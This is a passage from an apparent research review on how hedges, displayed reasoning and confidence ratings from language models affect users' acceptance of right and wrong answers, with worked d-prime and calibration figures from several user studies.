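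In the first-person condition, random hedges appear to have made readers more selective. Kim and colleagues explored this by splitting the results by whether the AI was right. Interpreting their figures requires a measure that doesn't change when readers lose the same amount of confidence in every answer. Suppose people accept an answer if their confidence is above some cut-off, and that most right answers are far above it while many wrong ones are just above it. The same drop in confidence then pushes more wrong answers than right ones below the cut-off, even though people have become no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

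Psychologists deal with this by using a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of right answers that people accept, and $F$ is the share of wrong answers they accept. The function $z$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, $d'$ is the distance between the two curves, and it doesn't change when confidence drops equally for all answers. A $d'$ of 0 means people can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

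The table shows this measure, calculated from the estimates Kim and colleagues report. "Accepted" means the participant's final answer matched the AI's. For the group without AI, it means the answer happened to match.

| Group and response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person hedges, response without a hedge | 92.9% | 56.4% | 1.31 |
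| First-person hedges, response with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal hedges, response without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal hedges, response with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 |

A first-person hedge lowered acceptance by 8.4 points for wrong answers and by 3.7 points for right ones. A uniform loss of confidence could explain the whole pattern, including the larger drop for wrong answers, because $d'$, a measure of how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, hardly changed. With impersonal hedges, $d'$ was lower for the hedged responses. Participants' accuracy supports the uniform-loss explanation. In the first-person group, it was 73.6% on responses without a hedge and 75.7% on those with one, and in the impersonal group it was 69.4% and 70.3%. Neither difference was significant.

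People who saw first-person hedges on some of the search engine's responses were more accurate than the control group even on the responses without hedges (73.6% against 63.9%), and they accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong answers. They seem to have become more careful with the system in general, perhaps because seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers led them to check the others.

These comparisons are rough. The estimates come from separate statistical models, the split by correctness was exploratory, and each half covers only four questions. $d'$ is also sensitive to small changes when acceptance is above 90%, as it was in two rows. The overall rise in accuracy is firmer evidence because Kim and colleagues preregistered that test.

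Some of the rise probably came from outside sources. Participants in the first-person group said they had used their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged responses and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. Across the two hedged groups, eleven people wrote that uncertainty had made them check the links in a response, and thirteen wrote that it had made them search for themselves. Hedges should prompt this kind of checking, but it means the experiment didn't measure user confidence based on the text alone. Participants in the trivia experiment had been told not to look anything up, so a random hedge could not have helped them in this way.

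First-person hedges may not have an advantage over impersonal ones. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. For individual responses, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more, by 13.8 points compared with 6.1 for first-person hedges. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with an average of 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that adds first-person hedges may therefore make some users less willing to use its system, even if the hedges make those users more accurate.

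People also interpreted hedges differently. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought they meant the system couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the system was trying to appear more human or avoid liability. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal disclaimer has little reason to check that particular answer.

### Doubt about displayed reasoning

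Many models now show some of their reasoning next to the answer, and doubt can appear there too. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people check simple factual claims using a model's answer and reasoning. The reasoning was either correct or flawed, and it ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. Each person saw all six combinations once.

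Participants accepted 96% of answers after a statement of certainty, 91% with no statement and 84% after a statement of doubt. They accepted 94% with correct reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. Changing one sentence from certainty to doubt therefore lowered acceptance by 12 points, more than the 8-point drop caused by flawed reasoning. Trust in the information followed the same pattern, averaging 4.14 on a five-point scale with certainty and 3.75 with doubt, compared with 4.09 for correct reasoning and 3.81 for flawed reasoning.

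An answer with flawed reasoning can still be correct, so the 86% acceptance rate is not the rate at which participants wrongly accepted answers. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California and then on the Atlantic, but it reaches the correct conclusion that Miami is not on the West Coast, so a person would be right to accept the answer. Most people could also answer this question without help, which may be why acceptance was so high in every condition.

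The experiment is evidence that a statement of certainty affects trust even when the reasoning is the same, but it can't show whether doubt helps people find wrong answers. The average effects of certainty and correctness also don't show whether doubt mattered more when the reasoning was flawed. It made no significant difference whether people saw the reasoning at once, after a short delay, or only if they clicked a button.

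Many participants commented that they had used the reasoning to check the model's logic. Several became suspicious when the reasoning didn't match the answer, and one wrote that this "made me more wary". Readers can find this cue themselves, even when the model expresses no doubt.

### False trust and arguments on both sides

A model can also convey doubt by giving reasons against its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared this with other kinds of explanation, using maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would mostly be unable to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus of $0.25 for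 each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

The researchers define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a user judges to be right:

$$\text{False trust}=\frac{\text{wrong answers judged right}}{\text{all answers judged right}}$$

Someone who accepted answers at random in this experiment would have a false trust of 50%. But false trust depends heavily on how often the model is wrong, so the figures can't be carried over to other settings. When participants saw arguments on both sides, they accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, and their false trust was 40.9%. If they had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers from a model that was right 90% of the time, their false trust would have been about 7%.

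The table shows the results for all five groups, with $d'$ worked out from the acceptance rates.

| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |
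| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Answer and the full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. Full reasoning gave the same overall accuracy as arguments for and against, 60.4%. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that arguments for and against were the only format that really improved this ability. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although the researchers write that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased it.

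When participants saw arguments on both sides, they accepted fewer wrong answers than when they saw the full reasoning, but also fewer right ones. This is preferable if acting on a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a medical dose, but it isn't evidence that participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The differences could also be due to chance. Each group made 200 judgements, so its accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points even if all the judgements were independent. The largest difference between groups, 60.4% against 53.8%, is only 1.3 times the standard error of the difference.

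The one-sided argument raised acceptance by 14 points for right answers and 4 points for wrong ones. This is a better result for explanations than that of Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer text raised users' confidence without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference may be noise, or it may have helped that the participants here had enough background to follow an argument about physics. The main finding of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, as Palod and colleagues describe it, is less favourable: explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

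Participants' sense of whether an explanation was helpful was a poor guide to whether the AI's answer was right. They said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument after DeepSeek R1 had answered. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

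### Confidence that people assume an AI has

When an answer has no hedge, readers have to decide how sure the model is. Their assumptions about AI may then raise their estimates before the wording has any effect. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) report seven preregistered experiments on how such assumptions work.

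In the first experiment, 113 people watched someone else choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the chooser seemed from 0 to 100. The chooser was supposedly another person in some blocks and a robot in others, but the researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, with the same accuracy and response times. On average, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 and the person's at 45.7.

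Participants also gave higher confidence ratings to fast choices, and to right choices over wrong ones (55.3 against 44.6). They attributed extra confidence to the robot beyond the effects of speed and correctness. This difference remained when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and when the task was to say which of two countries had more people. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, there was no significant difference. In another experiment, participants took advice from the algorithm more readily than the same advice from a person.

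None of these choosers wrote anything, so the experiments don't show how much confidence people attribute to a language model's text. Even if the 8.5-point difference between the robot and the person carried over to language models, it would be too small to explain all the overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, where users' average estimates were at least 17 points above the models' accuracy. The bias could still explain part of that overconfidence, and rewording an explanation may not remove that part.

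The last experiment suggests that the bias comes from people's earlier experience of how accurate an algorithm is. Participants first watched two algorithms and learned after each choice whether it was right. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Colombatto and Fleming then made both algorithms 65% accurate and stopped telling participants which choices were right. Participants still rated the algorithm that had done better earlier as more confident. Similarly, someone who has mostly seen a chatbot answer easy questions correctly may assume it is just as sure when it answers a hard one.

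## A simulation of hedging matched to model confidence

Hedges that follow the model's confidence should add information to users' estimates, rather than the noise that random hedges add. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by reusing responses from Experiment 2, in which participants read each answer worded with a randomly chosen level of certainty. The wording matched the model's confidence about a third of the time by chance, and the researchers scored only those responses.

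In the responses the researchers kept, users told right answers from wrong ones better than users who had read default explanations, and their estimates were better calibrated. The size of the improvement is less certain, mainly because the researchers decided what counted as a match between hedging and model confidence by looking at the same responses they scored.

### The selection rule

The rule turns the model's confidence $p$ into one of three levels of wording, using two thresholds:

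$$s(p)=\begin{cases}\text{not sure} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5, $\theta_1$ was 0.65 and $\theta_2$ was 0.75. In the toy question from the start of the study, model confidence in answer C is 0.46. This is below $\theta_1$, so the matching explanation begins "I am not sure that the answer is [C]".

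Suppose nine people judged this answer, one in each of the nine styles. The three who read "not sure" put the chance that C is right at 45%, 50% and 60%. The three who read "somewhat sure" gave 65%, 70% and 75%, and the three who read "sure" gave 80%, 85% and 95%. The rule keeps only the "not sure" estimates, so the average drops from 69% to 52%. It would have kept the "somewhat sure" estimates if the model's confidence had been 0.70, and the "sure" estimates if it had been 0.80.

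This filtering depends only on the model's confidence and the wording, both of which the researchers had fixed before anyone gave an estimate, so it doesn't pick out good estimates. It also keeps about a third of the estimates for each question, so the mix of easy and hard questions stays roughly the same.

If model confidence is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, only one answer in eight falls in the middle band, between 0.65 and 0.75. For GPT-3.5, the rule is therefore close to a choice between "not sure" and "sure".

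### How much of each gap closed

The table compares user results for the default explanations in Experiment 1 with those for the matched responses from Experiment 2. The last row follows the study in calling the trivia model GPT-4o, but the study ran gpt-4o-mini. The share closed is the improvement divided by the original gap. For GPT-3.5, user ECE fell by 0.114 and the original calibration gap was 0.160, so 71% of the gap closed.

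| Model | User ECE, default | User ECE, matched | Calibration gap closed | User AUC, default | User AUC, matched | Discrimination gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 71% | 0.589 | 0.694 | 65% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 48% | 0.602 | 0.652 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.165 | 0.111 | all of it | 0.593 | 0.689 | 51% |

On trivia, users ended up better calibrated than the model, which had an ECE of 0.141. This is possible because the hedges convey only a rough ranking of the model's confidence, and users decide for themselves what probability "not sure" stands for. They may well choose 40% or 50% for an answer to which the model gave a P(True) of 0.1. Because the model was underconfident on these questions, users who assigned higher probabilities than it did came closer to its actual accuracy. Users' overconfidence error fell from 0.084 to 0.008, the same as the model's,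 which suggests that most of their remaining error was underconfidence.

The discrimination gap would be hard to close completely with this rule, because three phrases convey less information than a probability with many decimal places. Suppose the model's confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, and has an AUC of 0.75. Splitting confidence into two levels at the midpoint between the curves lowers the AUC to about 0.68. Three well-spaced levels lower it only to about 0.72, which is the most a reader could achieve from the wording alone.

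Users' AUC of 0.694 with GPT-3.5 is within this range, so coarse wording may explain much of what remained of that gap. PaLM 2's own confidence was almost as good as GPT-3.5's, but its users reached an AUC of only 0.652. Something besides coarse wording must have lowered their AUC, perhaps the thresholds or the way they read the explanations.

### Matching or just more doubt

These gains could come from matching the hedges to the model's confidence, or just from adding doubt to answers that people had trusted too much. For discrimination, matching is clearly the better explanation. When Steyvers and colleagues scored all the responses in Experiment 2, with the hedges still random, the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The matched responses, which come from the same people reading the same texts, have AUCs of 0.65 to 0.69.

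For calibration, the amount of doubt matters a great deal. The earlier version of the study reports a first run of Experiment 2, with six styles of explanation and 40 participants for each of two models. Default explanations had produced an average user confidence of 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for PaLM 2. Explanations that began with "not sure" produced averages of 0.52 and 0.48, and both models were right about half the time. A model that opened every answer with "I am not sure" would therefore have removed nearly all of the average overestimate without using its own confidence at all. (Its users' ECE would still not be zero, because individual estimates would scatter around the average for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer is right.)

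PaLM 2's results in the two runs support the same conclusion. In the first run, the best thresholds were 0.80 and 0.85. Participants' questions were roughly balanced over four bands of model confidence from 0.2 to 1, so the simulation used "not sure" for about three quarters of the answers. User ECE was 0.134, lower than the model's own 0.154. In the second run, the best thresholds were 0.50 and 0.70, so the simulation used "not sure" for only about three eighths of the answers, and user ECE was 0.225. Users' AUC was nearly the same in both runs, at 0.655 and 0.652.

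The participants and styles also differed between the runs, so the thresholds may not explain the whole difference in ECE. Still, the 48% figure for PaLM 2's calibration gap looks fragile, since it would have been above 100% based on the first run. On the same basis, the 35% figure for its discrimination gap would have been 37%.

### Thresholds chosen on the same data

Steyvers and colleagues used a grid search to choose the thresholds separately for each model and experiment. They tried pairs of values from 0.25 to 1 for multiple-choice questions and from 0 to 1 for trivia, and kept the pair with the best combination of AUC and ECE, giving ECE a third of the weight of AUC. Because the search used the same estimates that produced the final scores, some of the chosen pair's advantage is probably luck that wouldn't carry over to new participants.

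They reply with a sensitivity analysis that scores every pair of thresholds instead of only the best pair. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 in both runs.

| GPT-3.5, Experiment 2 | User ECE | User AUC | Calibration gap closed | Discrimination gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run, best thresholds | 0.150 | 0.694 | 71% | 65% |
| Second run, average over all thresholds | 0.203 | 0.649 | 38% | 37% |
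| First run, best thresholds | 0.183 | 0.692 | 51% | 64% |
| First run, average over all thresholds | 0.217 | 0.631 | 29% | 26% |

The averages understate how well hedging could work, because they include pairs of thresholds that nobody would choose. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30, almost every answer counts as "sure", and with 0.90 and 0.95, most count as "not sure". In both cases the wording varies little with the model's confidence, so it can't help users much. Someone who chose sensible thresholds in advance would probably do better than the average and somewhat worse than the best pair. For GPT-3.5, that means closing between about 40% and 70% of each gap, if the second run is typical.

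In the second run, 52% of the threshold pairs gave at least moderate evidence (a Bayes factor above 3) that users' AUC was higher than with the default explanations, compared with 41% in the first run. The researchers conclude that the results are "not overly sensitive" to the thresholds. That is fair for the direction of the effect, but its size is quite sensitive, since the average pair closed only a little over half as much of each gap as the best pair did.

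Chance could more easily explain the improvement with PaLM 2 than the one with GPT-3.5. After filtering, each participant has only about 13 answers left, which makes an individual AUC very noisy. By a standard approximation, the standard error is about 0.02 for the average over 60 participants and about 0.024 for the difference from the Experiment 1 group. The improvement of 0.105 with GPT-3.5 is more than four times the standard error of the difference, but the improvement of 0.050 with PaLM 2 is only about twice that error, even before allowing for the search for thresholds. Choosing thresholds on half the participants and scoring the other half would give a cleaner estimate for both models.

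### Different people and different texts

Different participants also read the default and matched explanations. Those in Experiment 1 saw only default explanations, while those in Experiment 2 saw a mixture of all nine styles. A phrase such as "I am sure" may stand out more after several answers that began with "I am not sure". A large difference in ability between the two groups seems unlikely, because they came from the same recruitment site and judged questions from the same sets. Still, the comparison is weaker than one that randomly assigns people to default or matched explanations.

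The prompts are a more serious problem. To get a low-certainty explanation, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was not sure of its answer, which encourages it to look for objections. The short low-certainty explanation for the colliding carts starts by doubting [A], the right answer, and ends with "The correct answer is [D]." A reader who gives this explanation a low rating may be reacting to the contradiction rather than to the words "not sure".

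When the answer is wrong, the same prompt can produce a valid reason to doubt it. On a chemistry question asking which of four compounds is named incorrectly, GPT-3.5 chose [B], iron(III) nitrate, which is named correctly. Its default explanation defended the choice by correcting a mistake that option [B] doesn't contain. In the short low-certainty version, the model wrote that it was not sure because iron(III) nitrate is the correct name. This version gives a careful reader a sound argument against the answer as well as a hedge. If this happened often, part of the gain in discrimination came from better content, and adding the hedges alone would achieve less.

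Experiment 3 largely addresses this objection. Steyvers and colleagues had the model rewrite its own default explanation as if it were not sure, somewhat sure or very sure. The rewrites varied more in how they expressed doubt but could keep the original reasons. For the question about carts, the low-certainty version begins "I am not entirely sure, but I believe the answer is [A] Velocity" and then repeats the physics from the default explanation almost word for word.

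There were 81 participants, 40 for GPT-3.5 and 41 for PaLM 2. After the same kind of selection, GPT-3.5's users had an ECE of 0.158 and an AUC of 0.678, which closed 66% of the calibration gap and 55% of the discrimination gap. PaLM 2's users had an ECE of 0.195 and an AUC of 0.689, which closed 70% and 60% of the respective gaps. PaLM 2's users did better than in Experiment 2, although the rewriting gave the model less opportunity to produce new objections or contradict itself.

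This reply is weakened by its baseline, which is again the group from Experiment 1, and by its thresholds, which again come from the data they were tested on. The choice of thresholds also matters more in Experiment 3, where only 17% of threshold pairs gave moderate evidence of a better AUC, according to the earlier version of the study. The researchers suggest that the rewritten explanations affected readers less, which made the outcome depend more on the exact thresholds. Experiment 3 wasn't run for trivia, so it isn't clear how far changes in content explain the trivia result.

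### What might differ in a real system

The hedges in these experiments were uninformative across each participant's 40 questions, so participants had no way to discover that hedges could be useful. Someone who noticed "I am sure" on an obviously bad answer might have learned to ignore the wording. If a system always matched its hedges to its confidence, users might come to trust the hedges, and the gaps might shrink further than in the simulation.

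But they might not learn this without help. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants that argued for right or wrong answers. People came to rely more on the accurate assistants only if they learned the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

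That experiment varied how often an assistant was right, not whether its hedging was justified. Users would probably find it harder to learn whether hedging is justified, because they have to track hedged and unhedged answers separately. Jones and colleagues also cite research in which people could sometimes judge a human adviser's quality without feedback, for instance when the advice was much less accurate than their own guesses. But laypeople reading answers to exam questions will rarely be in that position.

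A real system would also change how often people see each phrase. Participants in Experiment 2 saw "not sure" on a third of the answers. Under GPT-3.5's thresholds, with confidence spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, the phrase would appear on more than half, and readers might soon skip over it. On an ordinary mix of questions, where the model is usually very confident, it would be much rarer and might attract more attention. The simulation can't capture either effect, because it assumes that the wording of other answers doesn't affect how people judge each one. The experiment with randomly hedged medical answers gives some reason to doubt this, since people seemed to become more careful with unhedged answers too.

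A single rule also has to serve readers who react differently to the same wording. Steyvers and colleagues averaged each participant's estimates for each of the nine styles, then correlated these averages between pairs of participants. The mean correlation was 0.55 for both multiple-choice groups and 0.34 for trivia. People therefore agreed only moderately on how much each style should raise or lower confidence, even after averaging had removed some of the noise. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which trains a small model to hedge in line with its confidence, has the same difficulty because it treats people's average reading of a hedge as correct, although individual readings vary substantially.

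### No gain in participants' own answers

Matched hedges helped participants judge the models' answers, but did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. A hedge can show that an answer is doubtful without indicating a better one. Participants were still right slightly less often than the models.

In the toy question used earlier to explain model confidence, for example, the invented probabilities are 0.46 for C, 0.29 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.08 for D. A reader given a perfectly matched hedge would know that C is more likely wrong than right. But the model gives every other option a lower probability, so C is still the best choice for a reader with no other information. The right answer is A, but the words "I am not sure that the answer is [C]" don't point the reader to it.

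Untrained people score about 35% on such questions. GPT-3.5's confidence in its own answer was below 35% only in part of the lowest confidence band, which also had the fewest available questions, so even perfect hedging would have given these participants little room to improve.

Participants also couldn't act on doubt in the usual ways. They had to choose one of the four options using what they knew and what the model had written, and couldn't leave a question blank or ask someone else. Outside the experiment, a user might have one right and one wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and time to check only the less convincing one. That user would find the mistake about 69% of the time with matched hedges, compared with 59% with default explanations.

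## Trials that gave people confidence information or feedback

In the simulation, people judged answers better when the hedging happened to match the model's confidence, but none of them used a system that always hedged that way. Four experiments came closer to testing such a system. One used answers from a model trained to sound sure only when right, and the other three displayed a confidence rating next to each answer. People usually relied more on answers that came with more confidence. This helped them reject wrong answers in one small trial, but there is little evidence that it made their own decisions more accurate. In one experiment, the rating made them more overconfident.

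### Training a model on a listener's reactions

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained language models to write answers that a reader would accept when the answers were right and reject when they were wrong. During training, the reader was another language model, called the "listener".

A small open model, Mistral 7B, first wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with a prompt that told it to express its confidence. The researchers deleted the answer itself from each response, so that the listener had to go by the phrasing. The listener then gave a probability of accepting the response, and anything above 0.66 (the median) counted as acceptance. Each response was also right or wrong, so there were four possible outcomes, which the researchers ranked as follows:

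$$(\text{right, accepted})\sim(\text{wrong, rejected})\succ(\text{right, rejected})\succ(\text{wrong, accepted})$$

Here $\sim$ means "as good as" and $\succ$ means "better than". The ranking produced about 14,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same question. Training then made the model more likely to write the better response in each pair. Because a convincing wrong answer ranks last, the training favours caution.

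In the simulation, a rule chose phrases to fit the model's confidence. Here nobody reads that confidence, and the model has to learn from outcomes alone which of its answers deserve doubt.

In the human test, the original Mistral 7B and the trained version each answered the same 100 trivia questions. Five people accepted or rejected the answers in a game that presented them as a teammate's. The researchers excluded answers to questions people already knew, which left 79 from the original model and 78 from the trained one. The table gives acceptance rates calculated from the published counts, and $d'$, the measure of discrimination that stays the same if people lose equal confidence in every answer.

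| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 0.27 |
| Trained | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 1.10 |

After training, people accepted about half as many wrong answers as before, and almost as many right ones. Their $d'$, which measures how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rose sharply, so general doubt can't explain the change. If acceptance counts as a confidence of 1 and rejection as 0, the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.70, close to the best results in the simulation.

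The trial is small, though. With 37 right answers from each model, the data are compatible with a 20-point drop in the acceptance of right answers, so it's too early to conclude that the caution didn't reduce it.

Some of the improvement may also have come from the model declining to answer. In an automated test on 1,000 other questions, the trained model gave no usable answer to 25% of them, compared with 0.8% for the original. If the human test included such responses at the same rate, about 20 of the 78 had no answer to accept, which could explain most of the fall from 32 to 17. Saying "I don't know" is better for users than a confident mistake, but it is a different fix from making the model's hedges match its confidence.

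The human test also doesn't show how much the listener contributed, because people judged only the original Mistral 7B and the version trained with the listener. The automated test included a third version, trained only to prefer right answers. The simulated listener's AUC was 0.54 for the original, 0.58 for the third version and 0.74 for the version trained with the listener, but the same listener model was used for both training and scoring. The original was a base model. For the chat version, which is closer to what people normally use, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.79 after training with the listener.

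The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at judging whether answers were right. Detail could help readers judge this if, as this model tended to, a model added it mainly to right answers. The training also had an odd side effect on the model's tone. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave the right answer with a confidence of 100% and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this tone off-putting.

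### Confidence ratings next to the answer

The other trials displayed a separate confidence rating without changing the answer's wording. A rating is harder to overlook than a hedge, and adding one doesn't change the reasons a model gives. These trials therefore show how people use explicit confidence information, but not whether they would pick up the same information from hedges.

#### Verbal labels

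Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues used verbal confidence labels in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study presented at an AI conference in 2026. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five options each. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a suggestion presented as an AI's, with a label saying the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions instead of using a real AI, and half of them were right.

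On eight of the 20 puzzles, the confidence label matched the suggestion, meaning it was high for a right one or low for a wrong one. The label was reversed on seven puzzles and in the middle on the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels.

This comparison sorts the suggestions by whether the label happened to fit, much as the simulation sorted hedges. It doesn't compare a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one, because no participant used either. Every participant saw all 20 puzzles in the same order, and the labels were nearly uninformative over the whole session. The two sets of suggestions also come from different puzzles. A wrong suggestion can hardly raise anyone's accuracy, whatever its label, so the gain in each set depends partly on how many of its suggestions were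 right.

Fregosi and colleagues looked at cases where the suggestion was right and the participant's first answer was wrong. They calculated an odds ratio that is above 1 if participants kept the wrong answer more often than they switched to the right one. It was 0.53 when the label showed high confidence and 5.96 when it showed low confidence, so a low label caused many people to pass up a correction.

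For participants whose first answer was right, a similar ratio compared how often they switched to a wrong suggestion with how often they ended up right. It was 0.46 with a high confidence label and 0.14 with a low one, so people mostly resisted wrong suggestions even when the system claimed to be highly confident. In a pilot without AI, only about 26% of answers were right. On puzzles this hard, people have many wrong answers to correct, so a system that sounds too unsure may do more harm than one that sounds too sure.

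All the suggestions had labels, so the experiment can't show whether a fitting label is better than none. Participants' ratings of how useful the suggestions were depended more on whether the label was high or low than on whether it fitted. On a four-point scale, suggestions with high labels averaged 2.48 and those with low labels 1.87, while those with fitting labels averaged 2.21 and those without 2.09.

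#### Percentages

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models on graded answers to estimate the probability that an answer was right. In their user study, 181 people in the United States each answered 60 MMLU questions with help from a chat version of Mistral 7B, and saw a confidence percentage next to its answer. The percentage came from the trained estimate, from the model without this training, or from a random number generator. Each version of the study had about 20 participants.

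Participants agreed with the model more often when the trained score was high than when it was low. The untrained model's scores were close together and gave people little information. Random scores had hardly any effect on whether people agreed.

That last result is surprising because Kim and colleagues found that people do react to randomly placed hedges in medical answers. One likely reason for the difference is that Kapoor and colleagues told participants after every question whether they had been right. Over 60 questions, people had a good chance to notice that the random scores were worthless. But the study didn't vary this feedback, so it can't confirm the explanation.

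Although people used the trained scores, their average accuracy was about the same whichever scores they saw. Having the model's answer at all made the biggest difference. One participant wrote that when they had no idea of the answer, they relied on the AI regardless of its score. The scores seemed to help the weakest participants most, but each version had only 20 people, so this finding depends on very few participants.

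The researchers had first tried the study with answers from GPT-3.5, chosen so that the model did well on most topics. Participants accepted nearly all the answers, which was reasonable. Confidence scores can only make a difference if the model is wrong often enough for users to gain by rejecting some of its answers.

### Stated confidence that is too high

Commercial systems may not provide a trained confidence estimate, or even token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to rate its confidence numerically. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing this number affects people.

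The 1,161 participants each answered ten yes-or-no reasoning questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. They could then revise their answers and probabilities. One group got no new information, another saw a model's answer, and a third saw the answer and the model's stated confidence. The model was GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 8B, chosen at random for each question. The payment rule gave participants an incentive to report their confidence honestly.

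| What participants saw | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence in own answer, before and after | Overconfidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 8.7 points |
| Model's answer and stated confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 14.6 points |

Participants ended up right about 70% of the time whether or not they saw the number, but their confidence in their own answers was 84.5% with it and 77.7% without it. Part of this difference was there from the start, when the group that saw the number was already slightly more confident and slightly less accurate. Compared with the change in the group that saw nothing new, overconfidence rose 4.2 points more among participants who saw the answer alone and 7.6 points more among those who saw the answer with the number. The number itself therefore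 added about 3.4 points of overconfidence, which is statistically significant, while its effect on accuracy, about 1.5 points, is not significant.

The models' stated confidence was much too high. On the 2,000 questions in the pool, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 94%, but it got only 68% right. o1 averaged 96% and got 81% right, and Llama 3.1 averaged 85% and got 62% right. Participants who saw the models' stated confidence adjusted their own confidence in the answers towards it.

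The models' stated confidence was related to their accuracy. When a model stated more than 90%, it was right 76% to 80% of the time, depending on how sure the participant had been. At 90% or below, it was right about half the time, which is chance on a yes-or-no question. But small differences in stated confidence near the top of the scale went with large differences in accuracy. For GPT-4o, accuracy fell by about 26 points when stated confidence fell by 10. On the line that Sun and colleagues fitted, a stated 95% corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%, and a stated 85% to about 44%, which a user who sees "85%" has no reason to suspect.

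When the model's stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, seeing its answer didn't make participants more accurate. Their overconfidence rose by 13 points when they saw the answer alone and by 16 points when they also saw the stated confidence, so most of the increase came from the answer.

Seeing the model's stated confidence may have helped one group, participants who were unsure of their own answer when the model's confidence was above 90%. Compared with people who saw nothing new, their accuracy rose by about 21 points when they saw the model's answer with the confidence figure and about 15 points when they saw the answer alone. But the figure also raised their overconfidence by about 8 points more than the answer alone did.

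### Acceptance, correct decisions and confidence

The four trials measured different things, which partly explains why their results look inconsistent.

| Trial | What people saw | How it related to correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Surer or less sure wording | Training rewarded a match | Accepted fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Verbal label | Fitted on 8 puzzles, reversed on 7 | Correct decisions rose by 20 points where it fitted, 2 where reversed |
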